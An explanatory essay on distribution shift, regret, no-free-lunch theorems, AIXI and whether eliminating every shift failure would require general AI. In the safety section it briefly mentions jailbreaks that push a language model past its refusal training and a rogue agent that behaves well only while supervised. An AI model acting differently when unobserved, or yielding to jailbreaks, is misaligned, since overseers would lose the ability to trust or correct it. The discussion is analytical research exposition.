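# Generalisation across all environments as a requirement for general AI

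## What does it mean for an AI system to fail under distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which an AI system is trained and those it encounters in use. For example, a medical model may be used in a hospital with different scanners, a self-driving car trained in a dry city may have to drive in snow, or a language model may have to work with laws and software newer than its training data. Systems that scored well in testing often do worse after such a change, and some cause harm. One argument about general AI holds that removing all of these failures requires a system that does well in every environment it could encounter, that this ability is what "general AI" means, and that it is very hard to build. Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what counts as an environment and as doing well in one.

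### When training and use match

An image classifier learns from examples, each of which pairs an input X (say, a chest X-ray) with a correct answer, or label, Y (pneumonia or no pneumonia). A probability distribution over these pairs specifies how often each kind of image occurs with each label. The standard theory of learning assumes that developers draw their examples independently from one distribution, and that the cases the classifier is later used on come from that same distribution.

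Under this assumption there are real guarantees. Suppose training picks one rule out of a finite set of H candidates, using N examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the textbook bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the examples and the true error rate differ, for all the candidate rules at once, by at most

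√( (ln 2H + ln 1/δ) / 2N )

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 0.031. A rule that misclassifies 5% of the training images will then misclassify at most about 8% of new ones. The bound has to cover every candidate because training chooses its rule after seeing the data, but it depends on H only through its logarithm. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so theorists instead count the distinct ways in which a class of rules can label a finite sample. The resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks. Developers use a simpler check and test the network on examples they kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to that test when there is one finished classifier.

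A shift failure is a loss or harm that occurs because the distribution changes from P in training to Q in use. Zhao writes the error under Q as the error under P plus an extra term for the change. More examples from P give a more precise estimate of the error under P but don't help estimate the extra term. Generalisation, in the broad sense, means doing well on situations that were not in the training data, whether they come from P or from Q.

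### One X-ray model, three kinds of shift

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network at Indiana University. They trained a neural network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

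Most of that drop came from losing a shortcut rather than diagnostic skill. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so the network could raise its pooled score to 0.931 partly by recognising the hospital. The two sites' images are easy to tell apart. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of them, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. On Mount Sinai's images alone the same diagnostic network scored 0.805, and on the NIH images alone 0.733, so it ranked Indiana's patients at least as well as it ranked patients within either training site.

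To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that only the pneumonia rates of the two training sites varied. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the training sites and 0.732 in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut, by setting the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, raised the score on the training sites to 0.899 and lowered it in Indiana to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the site had only 39 pneumonia cases. A shift also does not always cause a failure, since the team found no significant drop in two of the five comparisons between sites in the original data.

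A move like this one bundles together several changes, and statisticians sort them by what stays the same.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), while the right answer for any given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and Indiana's were 50. Scanners differ too, even within one building. Mount Sinai's emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer than its wards did, and the archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours, with air in white. A network trained without inverted images may fail to reach the diagnosis that a radiologist can still make from them.

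**Label shift** is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of flu season, when pneumonia looks the same as it did in summer but a patient with the symptoms is more likely to have it.

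Zech's team also trained a network on Mount Sinai's images alone and set its alarm threshold at each site to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the patients it flagged, 48% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.1% in Indiana. Most of this drop comes from label shift, the change in the base rate. Indiana's 1% prevalence alone would have cut the figure to about 1.7%, even if the network had kept its Mount Sinai error rates. Label shift has a known correction, which is to estimate the new base rate and reweight the predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to make the estimate with the existing predictor, even if it is biased or inaccurate.

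**Concept shift** is a change in the link between input and answer, P(Y | X). Label shift also changes P(Y | X), as the flu example shows, so the term is most useful when the meaning of the evidence or the label has changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists new diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions as causes, and ranks concept shift as the most severe kind. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy opacity in the lungs, which might have been labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. In the three-hospital data, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a patient as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. The same image could therefore be labelled positive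 in New York and negative in Indiana, and the images alone would not reveal the difference. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this annotation shift and warns that correcting it may take a slow recalibration of the labels or partial relabelling.

In practice, these kinds of shift occur together. Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's 34.2% to sicker patients, many of them too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and to looser labelling, so the figure reflects both label shift and concept shift. This matters because different kinds of shift need different repairs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a method that handles a change of scanner well fails when the prevalence has changed. A shift can also occur when the model stays at the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues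 (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report on a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, collected eleven months later.

### Environments and contexts

The actions of an agent, such as a robot or a program that operates a computer, help determine what it encounters next. One mistake can take it into situations that its training never covered. By contrast, a classifier's label for one X-ray does not affect which X-ray comes next.

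An environment is whatever a system receives inputs from and acts on, including the rules by which it responds. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually models an environment as a Markov decision process. Its parts are:

- a set of states S, the ways things can stand;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
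- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step;
- a distribution over starting states.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected total reward from following it, and the optimal policy for an environment is the one with the highest return. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model also includes an observation function, which maps the true state to what the agent's sensors receive.

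Describing distribution shift requires many environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of environments as a contextual Markov decision process. This adds a context c to the standard Markov decision process. The context stays fixed during an episode (one run from start to finish) and determines the starting states, transitions, rewards and observations. Each value of c gives one environment. The agent may be able to observe all, part or none of the context.

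In Procgen, a suite of video games for testing agents, the context is the number the program uses to generate a level. Agents typically train on 200 levels and are then tested on levels drawn from the full set, including those 200. For an agent that plans medical treatment, the context is the patient, since patients respond differently to the same drug. For a self-driving car, it includes the city, the weather and the road surface.

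For an agent, then, distribution shift is a difference between the contexts it was trained in and the contexts it is used in. The terms from the X-ray case apply loosely here. A new camera changes only the observations, so it resembles covariate shift. A change in the transitions or rewards is closer to concept shift, because it can change which action is correct in a situation that looks the same.

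Agents need a lot of trial and error, so developers often train them in simulators. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, notes that simulators learned from existing data are always approximate and can be badly wrong outside the range of that data. He concludes that a mismatch between the training environment and the real one is inevitable.

### Zero-shot generalisation and adaptation

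A system can cope with a new environment in two ways. Zero-shot generalisation means doing well there without further training in it, or, in Jeen's phrase, with "zero practice shots". Adaptation means improving in the new environment from experience gathered there. A hospital that uses the X-ray model as supplied relies on zero-shot generalisation. If its staff first retrain the model on a few thousand local images, the model adapts.

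Adaptation and zero-shot generalisation overlap for agents with a memory. Kirk and colleagues allow no training on the test environments and no data from them before the test begins, but they let the policy base its choices on everything that has happened so far in the episode. A robot that slips on its first step and then walks more carefully has adapted, but its performance still counts as zero-shot because no one has retrained it.

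They also explain why zero-shot performance matters even for agents that keep learning. An agent has to perform reasonably well when it is first deployed, or deploying it would not be safe. In high-stakes uses, someone may also have to audit the policy, and they would have to repeat the audit after every update.

### Regret

A common way to score an agent under shift is the generalisation gap, its return in the training environments minus its return in the new ones. But an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it is equally bad everywhere, and a large gap may only mean that the new environments are harder, so that no policy could have done better. Regret avoids both problems by subtracting the return of the agent's policy in an environment from the return of the best possible policy for that environment.

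Suppose a robot carries blood samples from a ward to a laboratory, by either the lift or a long corridor. It earns 10 points on delivery and loses 1 point for every minute the trip takes. In hospital A, where it trained, the lift takes 2 minutes and the corridor 6, so the lift earns 8 points and the corridor 4. Training produces the policy "always take the lift", which is optimal there. Hospital B has the same layout, but its lift is so busy that the trip by lift takes 30 minutes. Hospital C's lift is not busy, but the building is much bigger, so the trip takes 9 minutes by lift and 12 by corridor.

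| Hospital | Return by lift | Return by corridor | Regret of "always take the lift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | −20 | 4 | 24 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The policy is the same in each row. In C it earns 7 points less than in A, which counts as a loss under the generalisation gap, even though no policy could do better in C. In B it earns 24 points less than the best possible policy would. Regret measures the size of such a loss but not its cause, so a robot that acts incompetently and one that competently pursues an unintended goal (goal misgeneralisation) can have the same regret.

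A robot with a memory can use a better policy and take the corridor if the lift has not come within 3 minutes. In A and C the lift comes at once, so regret stays at zero. In B the robot delivers after 9 minutes and earns 1 point, for a regret of 3. Adapting within the episode removes most of the loss, but some remains because the benchmark is a policy made for hospital B, which takes the corridor immediately. A robot that took the corridor immediately in every hospital would have a regret of 4 in A. If A and B look alike from the ward, no policy has zero regret in both.

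## Why would removing every such failure require general AI?

With three hospitals, anyone can check the delivery robot's regret in each one. The argument about general AI applies the same test to every environment that a system could meet. It has four premises:

1. A shift failure occurs because a system meets an environment unlike those it trained in.
2. Removing every shift failure therefore requires low regret in every environment that may arise.
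3. The world is open, so nothing limits in advance which environments may arise.
4. A system with low regret in all of them is a general AI.

The conclusion is that only a general AI could be free of shift failures. The further claim that such a system is very hard to build depends on how much "every environment" covers. No single work seems to make the whole argument, but researchers state parts of it, sometimes while arguing for a different conclusion.

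The requirement of low regret is strict. If E is the set of environments that may arise, the system must satisfy

regret(e) ≤ ε for every e in E,

where ε is a loss small enough to accept. A good average is not enough. A robot with a regret of 0 in 999 hospitals and 24 in one more has an average regret of 0.024 and still has a shift failure.

### Safety failures as shift failures

A system without shift failures would be considerably safer, according to Plaut in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. His simplified argument is that developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is a difference between the two environments. *Distributional Shifts*, a topic page on a discussion forum, similarly argues that catastrophic behaviour that is very rare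 on training inputs can become probable as the inputs move away from them.

Besides the X-ray models, Plaut cites a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that one cause was the car's inability to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. Plaut also includes jailbreaks, in which an adversary deliberately produces the shift by designing inputs to get past a language model's training to refuse harmful requests.

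Plaut's most debatable case is rogue AI, in which an agent pursues goals that its designers did not intend. Researchers usually describe this as a fault in the agent's goals, but nobody can observe those goals directly. Plaut instead asks whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others. An agent may behave well only while people supervise it, and he counts the change from supervised to unsupervised as a distribution shift.

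Plaut admits several exceptions. Some faults were already present in training, but developers missed or accepted them. A fault that occurs once in a million trips may never appear in testing and then occur every week in a large fleet, with no change in the environment. Several agents can also cause harm together even if each would be safe alone. The technical problems behind privacy concerns also seem to him largely unrelated to shift. He offers the framing as one useful view of AI safety among others. His examples support the claim that many safety failures are shift failures, but they do not establish what proportion are.

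### An open world

In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) draws the openness of the world as nested regions. The innermost is the task. Around it are the situations the system can represent, then those its designers know about, and then a "presumably unbounded" space of further possibilities.

One of Dietterich's examples is a classifier that identifies the freshwater insects researchers use to judge the health of streams. His team trained it on 54 kinds of insect and reached about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the team estimated an error rate of about 20% in telling new kinds from the 54 known ones, and he considers the classifier unusable until someone solves that problem.

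A longer list of species would help with insects, but not with things that did not exist when the developers made the list, such as COVID-19 in chest X-rays or a new kind of electric board on the road. Plaut makes the same point about agents, which may meet situations that were not even possible when they were trained. *Open-world Machine Learning* (2024), a review of the field, calls the usual assumption of a stationary environment "rather naive".

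The rules of an environment can also change. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, imagine a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. They borrow the term Knightian uncertainty from economics, where it means uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. In their proposed test games, the transitions, rewards, actions and observations can change abruptly at any point. This goes beyond the contextual Markov decision process, whose context stays fixed for a whole episode.

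These cases show that nobody can list in advance every environment a system will meet. It does not follow that there is no limit on those environments. For example, a self-driving car will encounter vehicles its designers never imagined, but all of them will obey the laws of physics.

### Four readings of "every environment"

"Every environment" could mean every logically possible environment, every computable one, every one the real world may present, or every one within a stated operating domain. Plaut gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on clear work surfaces.

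If the phrase covers every logical possibility, the robot must also cope with kitchens in which pressing a button has effects that follow no pattern. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) considered such an unrestricted set of environments for their mathematical definition of machine intelligence and rejected it. Some of its members have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the next section explains, concern similarly unrestricted sets. No system, including a general AI, could have low regret throughout such a set, so the claim that only a general AI could do it would be true only in an empty sense.

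Legg and Hutter settled on environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are still infinitely many of these, with no upper bound on their complexity, and the two researchers saw no evidence that the physical universe falls outside the set. They define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run.

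Even a very high score on this measure does not guarantee low regret everywhere. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−100), so an agent could fail there completely and lose almost nothing from its score. Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. After twelve rounds any intelligent player will say "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in round thirteen. For Legg and Hutter, the intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if it turns out badly. Another program could run the same game but make "No" the fatal answer in round thirteen. The first twelve rounds would look the same, so no policy is safe in both games. The demand for low regret everywhere therefore cannot be met on the computable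 reading either.

The real-world reading is narrower. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses "universality" to mean competence at "any task that could be practically tackled within our universe". He distinguishes this from the set of all possible tasks in the no-free-lunch theorem, because the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. The coffee robot might face a vase on the counter, a child's hand, or a coffee machine not yet invented. Such a world has regularities to learn, so the abstract impossibility results do not settle the matter. The argument is most plausible on this reading, because developers cannot train or test a system on cases they cannot list, so it has to generalise to them. But generalising may not always be enough. Plaut points out that breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and that the robot's training is consistent with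 all three.

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. In safety-critical design, as Dietterich describes it, engineers define the task and the domain, list the known hazards, put a margin of safety around each, and then look for the best controller that respects the margins. A manufacturer might sell the coffee robot for use only on clear surfaces with two named machines. If only failures inside the domain count, removing them often does not require general AI, since a narrow system can do well throughout a narrow domain. But a domain such as "all public roads in all weather" still includes much of the open world. Conditions can also move outside the domain after deployment, and Dietterich warns that a small change can cause a new kind of failure in a highly optimised design.

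### Chollet's scale of generalisation

Chollet's scale describes how much novelty a system can handle, and universality lies beyond its far end. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every position does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Chollet places three levels above it.

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| Local generalisation | New cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many similar ones |
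| Broad generalisation | Unforeseen situations across a broad category of related tasks | Entering an unfamiliar kitchen and making coffee |
| Extreme generalisation | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

Local generalisation is what the standard guarantees for matching distributions describe. Most shift failures begin where it ends.

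The scale also exposes a gap in the argument. The set of environments that may arise depends on the system and its job. A coffee robot that never failed in any kitchen would need broad generalisation, which Chollet compares to human-level ability in a single area of activity. It would not need to write contracts or plan medical treatment. The argument therefore leads to general AI only if the system's job is open-ended, or if a single system must handle every use of AI.

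Chollet also distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met before, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. If a programmer foresees vases and writes a rule that steers the coffee robot's arm around them, the first vase is new to the robot but not to the programmer, and the robot avoids it because of the programmer's foresight. The open world requires developer-aware generalisation because it contains situations that are outside both the training data and the designers' knowledge.

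### Must a general AI generalise this far?

It is fairly easy to accept that a system with low regret everywhere would be a general AI, but the reverse claim, that a general AI must have low regret everywhere, needs its own defence. Several researchers hold some version of this reverse claim. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, call robustness to the novel situations of an open world a pillar of general intelligence. Samothrakis and colleagues want game-playing agents to adapt to unannounced rule changes if research on games is to contribute to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, cited unsolved distribution shift as a reason to doubt that OpenAI was close to AGI.

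Whether removing every such failure would require general AI depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Legg and Hutter condensed a large collection of definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they said the range must include possibilities "which cannot be wholly anticipated", so generalisation is part of what they mean by intelligence. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) contrasts their definition with a more practical one from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which does not require such an all-encompassing range.

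Chollet rejects an absolute scale, calling universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal, and uses "general AI" for systems about as general as humans. He argues that human intelligence is broad but specialised, much as a fit human body can climb mountains and swim lakes but cannot survive on Venus. People find near-optimal answers to small puzzles that ask for the shortest route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high on their own measure compared with some learning algorithms.

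In a theoretical paper, Majumdar (2026) also ties generality to a chosen scope, defining AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. He argues that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution, and that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI.

None of these definitions requires low regret in every environment. Chollet's requires human breadth, and people make mistakes in unfamiliar places. Legg and Hutter's uses a weighted average, which can be high despite failures in complex environments. A general AI in either sense could therefore still have shift failures. But removing every such failure would require general AI under both definitions, at least on the real-world reading. A system with low regret in everything the world may present would match or exceed human breadth.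 It would also do well in simple computable environments, since people can run those on an ordinary computer and connect the system to them.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Critics of the argument can deny that low regret everywhere is necessary. Developers might prevent failures by keeping a system within its operating domain, or by having it ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar, as Plaut proposes. Lehman and colleagues count an agent as robust if it can "succeed or at least fail gracefully", which is a lower bar than low regret. A coffee robot that stops when it sees a vase makes no coffee, so it has some regret, but it breaks nothing. This is a shift failure if the aim is to remove every loss, but not if the aim is to remove only serious harm.

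The other objection is that competence in every environment is not sufficient for safety. Regret depends on the reward function, so an agent can have zero regret and still cause harm if that function leaves out something people care about. An agent that behaves well only under supervision also doesn't necessarily lack competence, since it may understand both the supervised and unsupervised situations very well.

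## Can any system do well in every possible environment?

No system can do well in every logically possible environment. The standard proofs are the no-free-lunch theorems. The best known, which David Wolpert published in 1996, is about a learner that sees the correct yes-or-no labels for some inputs and has to predict the labels of the others. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Wolpert proved that every learner gets an average of 50% of the unseen labels right if all possible labellings count equally. A year later Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about optimisation, the search for the option with the best score. No search method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible ways of scoring the options.

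### A proof with three inputs

Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, each have the label 0 or 1, and all eight possible labellings are equally likely. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. The table compares a learner that always guesses the same label as B with one that always guesses the opposite. The labelling 011 means that A is 0 and B and C are 1.

| Labels seen for A and B | Labellings that fit | "Same as B" is right in | "Opposite of B" is right in |
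|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each learner is right in four labellings out of eight. No other learner can do better, because two labellings always fit what it has seen, and they differ only in the label of C. A learner that guesses 0 with probability p is also right half the time, since p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. The argument works for any number of inputs, because every labelling that fits the training data can be paired with another that differs at just one unseen input.

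In each labelling, some rule labels C correctly, so a learner's regret is its probability of getting C wrong. A learner that makes definite guesses has a regret of 0 in four labellings and 1 in the other four. A learner that tosses a coin has a regret of 1/2 in all eight. No learner can keep its regret below 1/2 in every labelling, so even with three inputs, low regret in every environment is impossible.

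In a world without patterns, these failures happen even when new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook version of the theorem, where there is no shift between the two, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly, even though another learner would get every answer right. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish tasks that a learner cannot learn from unusual inputs on which a trained model fails.

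### Structure in real data

The usual reply is that the real world has patterns. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a string of a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The probability that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits or more is less than about 1 in 500,000. Treating all labellings as equally likely therefore means assuming that the data almost certainly have no pattern.

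They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take n examples with random labels from C classes, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

cross-entropy ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n)(K + 2 log₂ K + log(1/δ) + c),

where c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. Cross-entropy is a penalty for giving the correct labels low probability, and uniform guessing incurs a penalty of ln C. A classifier can beat guessing on random labels only by memorising them, which takes up space in its program. With 100 million random yes-or-no labels, for example, a classifier of a million bits can lower the penalty by only about 1%, from 0.693 to 0.686.

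Unlike random labels, real labels can often be compressed. A classifier that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, because likely labels can have short codes. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data and on two standard image collections, then added the size of the compressed network to the size of the coded labels. For most of the tables and for both image collections, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

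To learn such patterns, a learner needs a suitable inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it prefer one explanation of its data to another that fits equally well. One experiment tested whether a bias designed for one kind of data could help with another. Researchers converted tables on topics such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, turning each column into a pixel, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks performed well, even though they are built to find patterns among neighbouring pixels and the tables have no such patterns. The researchers found that the networks' preference for simple rules could explain nearly all of this success.

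Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas. Even randomly initialised networks of the GPT-2 design, which had not been trained on any text, gave higher probability to simple sequences.

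Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are no argument against using one learner for many problems. Such a learner could choose among specialised methods by testing them on held-out data. If that data comes from the same distribution as the cases the learner will face later, the bound implies that 20,000 test cases are enough to choose among 100 million candidates with little risk of a misleading score.

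That bound does not cover shifts, and a simple rule can still fail after one, as the pneumonia network's reliance on recognising the hospital did. People also collected the datasets because they expected to find something predictable in them, so the datasets may make the world look more orderly than it is. Goldblum and colleagues add that transformers, the design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation per input, so they cannot run many simple algorithms that would generalise well, and they sometimes learn shortcuts instead.

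### Universal intelligence and AIXI

The same preference for simplicity appears in the universal intelligence measure, which halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. Legg and Hutter could not weight the environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They chose weights that favour simple environments because people already earn marks on intelligence tests for preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58.

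*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification, which appeals to simplicity.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with elaborate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has a low weight because describing it takes a long program, but every policy is optimal there.

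AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts by using each computable environment's weight as its prior probability. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of environments that predicted the observation well and lower that of the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across the environments that remain.

This method breaks the tie for the three inputs. Suppose that A and B both have the label 0, and that the shortest programs for 000 and 001 are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the method predicts that C is 0 with a probability of 0.8. The prediction will still probably be wrong if the true labelling is 001, because the method only moves its likely errors to the more complex labellings.

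AIXI gets the top score almost by definition, because it maximises the same weighted average of rewards that the measure uses as a score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that policies a computer can run come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. One such policy looks up AIXI's choices in a stored table for a long initial period and ignores what happens afterwards, when rewards count for very little. The proof shows that a good table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in. Measuring an agent's score is also difficult, because a computer can approach the exact value only in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

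### How a bad prior can mislead AIXI

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This matters little if a learner only has to predict a computable sequence of bits, because changing the machine changes the bound on its errors by at most a constant.

Leike and Hutter proved that an agent that acts has no such protection. They take any computable policy π and construct a prior that favours one environment. As long as the agent follows π, this environment behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments. If the agent ever departs from π, it receives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

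Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives this threatening environment a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%. While the agent follows π, the threatening environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so no observation can change that probability. Departing from π then has an expected value of at most about 0.09, even if it would earn the maximum reward in the usual mixture. If the agent expects π to earn more than 0.1, it will stick to π and so never discover that the threat was false.

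In one example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. π gets only every third bit right, and so does AIXI with this prior, whereas random guessing would get half right. The prior can make AIXI's universal intelligence score, measured with a different machine, almost as low as possible. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets a nearly perfect score under some choice of machine.

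They also examined Pareto optimality, a weaker standard that does not depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard in the set of all computable environments. If two policies differ, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. Some computable environment gives full reward forever after one choice and nothing after the other, and another environment does the reverse, so each policy does better than the other in at least one environment. These paired environments resemble the pairs of labellings in the no-free-lunch proof, but they are computable and quite simple.

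Leike and Hutter regard the machines that produce their bad priors as unnatural. But nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural machine, and requiring a short translation to some reference machine leaves open how to choose that reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

In Markov decision processes where an agent can always get back to any state, a Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead eventually acts optimally, even with a bad prior. Where mistakes can be irreversible, extra exploration helps but is risky. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp, another exploring agent, approaches optimal behaviour on average in every computable environment, but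 Leike and Hutter note that it must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, because it then only has to choose the best of the bad options that remain.

### Generality relative to a distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) avoids these problems by defining AGI relative to a distribution of tasks. His definition has nine conditions, including adaptation, transfer between tasks and obedience to constraints. The breadth condition requires an agent to reach a set level of performance on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

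He shows that whether an agent qualifies can depend on the distribution of tasks. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another will qualify if the distribution contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second. He also shows that, for a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest average performance under any distribution equals its performance on its worst task. An agent can therefore guarantee a good average under every distribution only by doing well on every task, which is the same strict requirement as low regret in every environment.

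Majumdar's claim that an arbitrarily small shift can disqualify an agent is weaker than it looks. His proof starts with a distribution, picks a task that the agent fails, and moves a fraction η of the probability to that task:

new distribution = (1 − η) × old distribution + η × failing task.

The agent now fails at least a fraction η of the time, so it violates the breadth condition if η is greater than δ, the fixed failure rate that the condition tolerates. The theorem assumes that η is greater than δ, so the proof covers only shifts larger than δ.

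Suppose the definition allows a 5% failure rate and the agent currently fails 1% of tasks. If the agent already failed the chosen task before the shift, its failure rate afterwards is 0.01(1 − η) + η. This exceeds 0.05 only if η, the share of probability moved to that task, is greater than about 0.0404. A shift of less than 4%, whichever tasks it affects, changes the failure rate by less than 4 percentage points, so the agent still meets the breadth condition. An arbitrarily small shift can break the condition only if the agent is already at the 5% limit.

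Majumdar's theorem on universal robustness has a similar gap. The robustness condition limits how often a disturbance to a task, such as a rewording or noise, may reduce performance by more than a set amount. He claims that the condition fails if such a drop has any positive probability. His proof uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only when the tolerated rate δ is zero. If the condition allows such a drop on 5% of tasks and it happens on only 1%, the agent meets the condition.

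Majumdar also argues that no computer program can examine an arbitrary agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out such general tests of program behaviour. But the theorem concerns programs with no limit on their running time, while his definition limits the resources an agent can use. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, an evaluator could run the agent on each task. The problem is more serious if there are infinitely many tasks.

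These errors do not affect his main point, that generality is relative to a distribution. But an agent can tolerate some shift in that distribution, and how much depends on the gap between its current failure rate and the rate its users accept.

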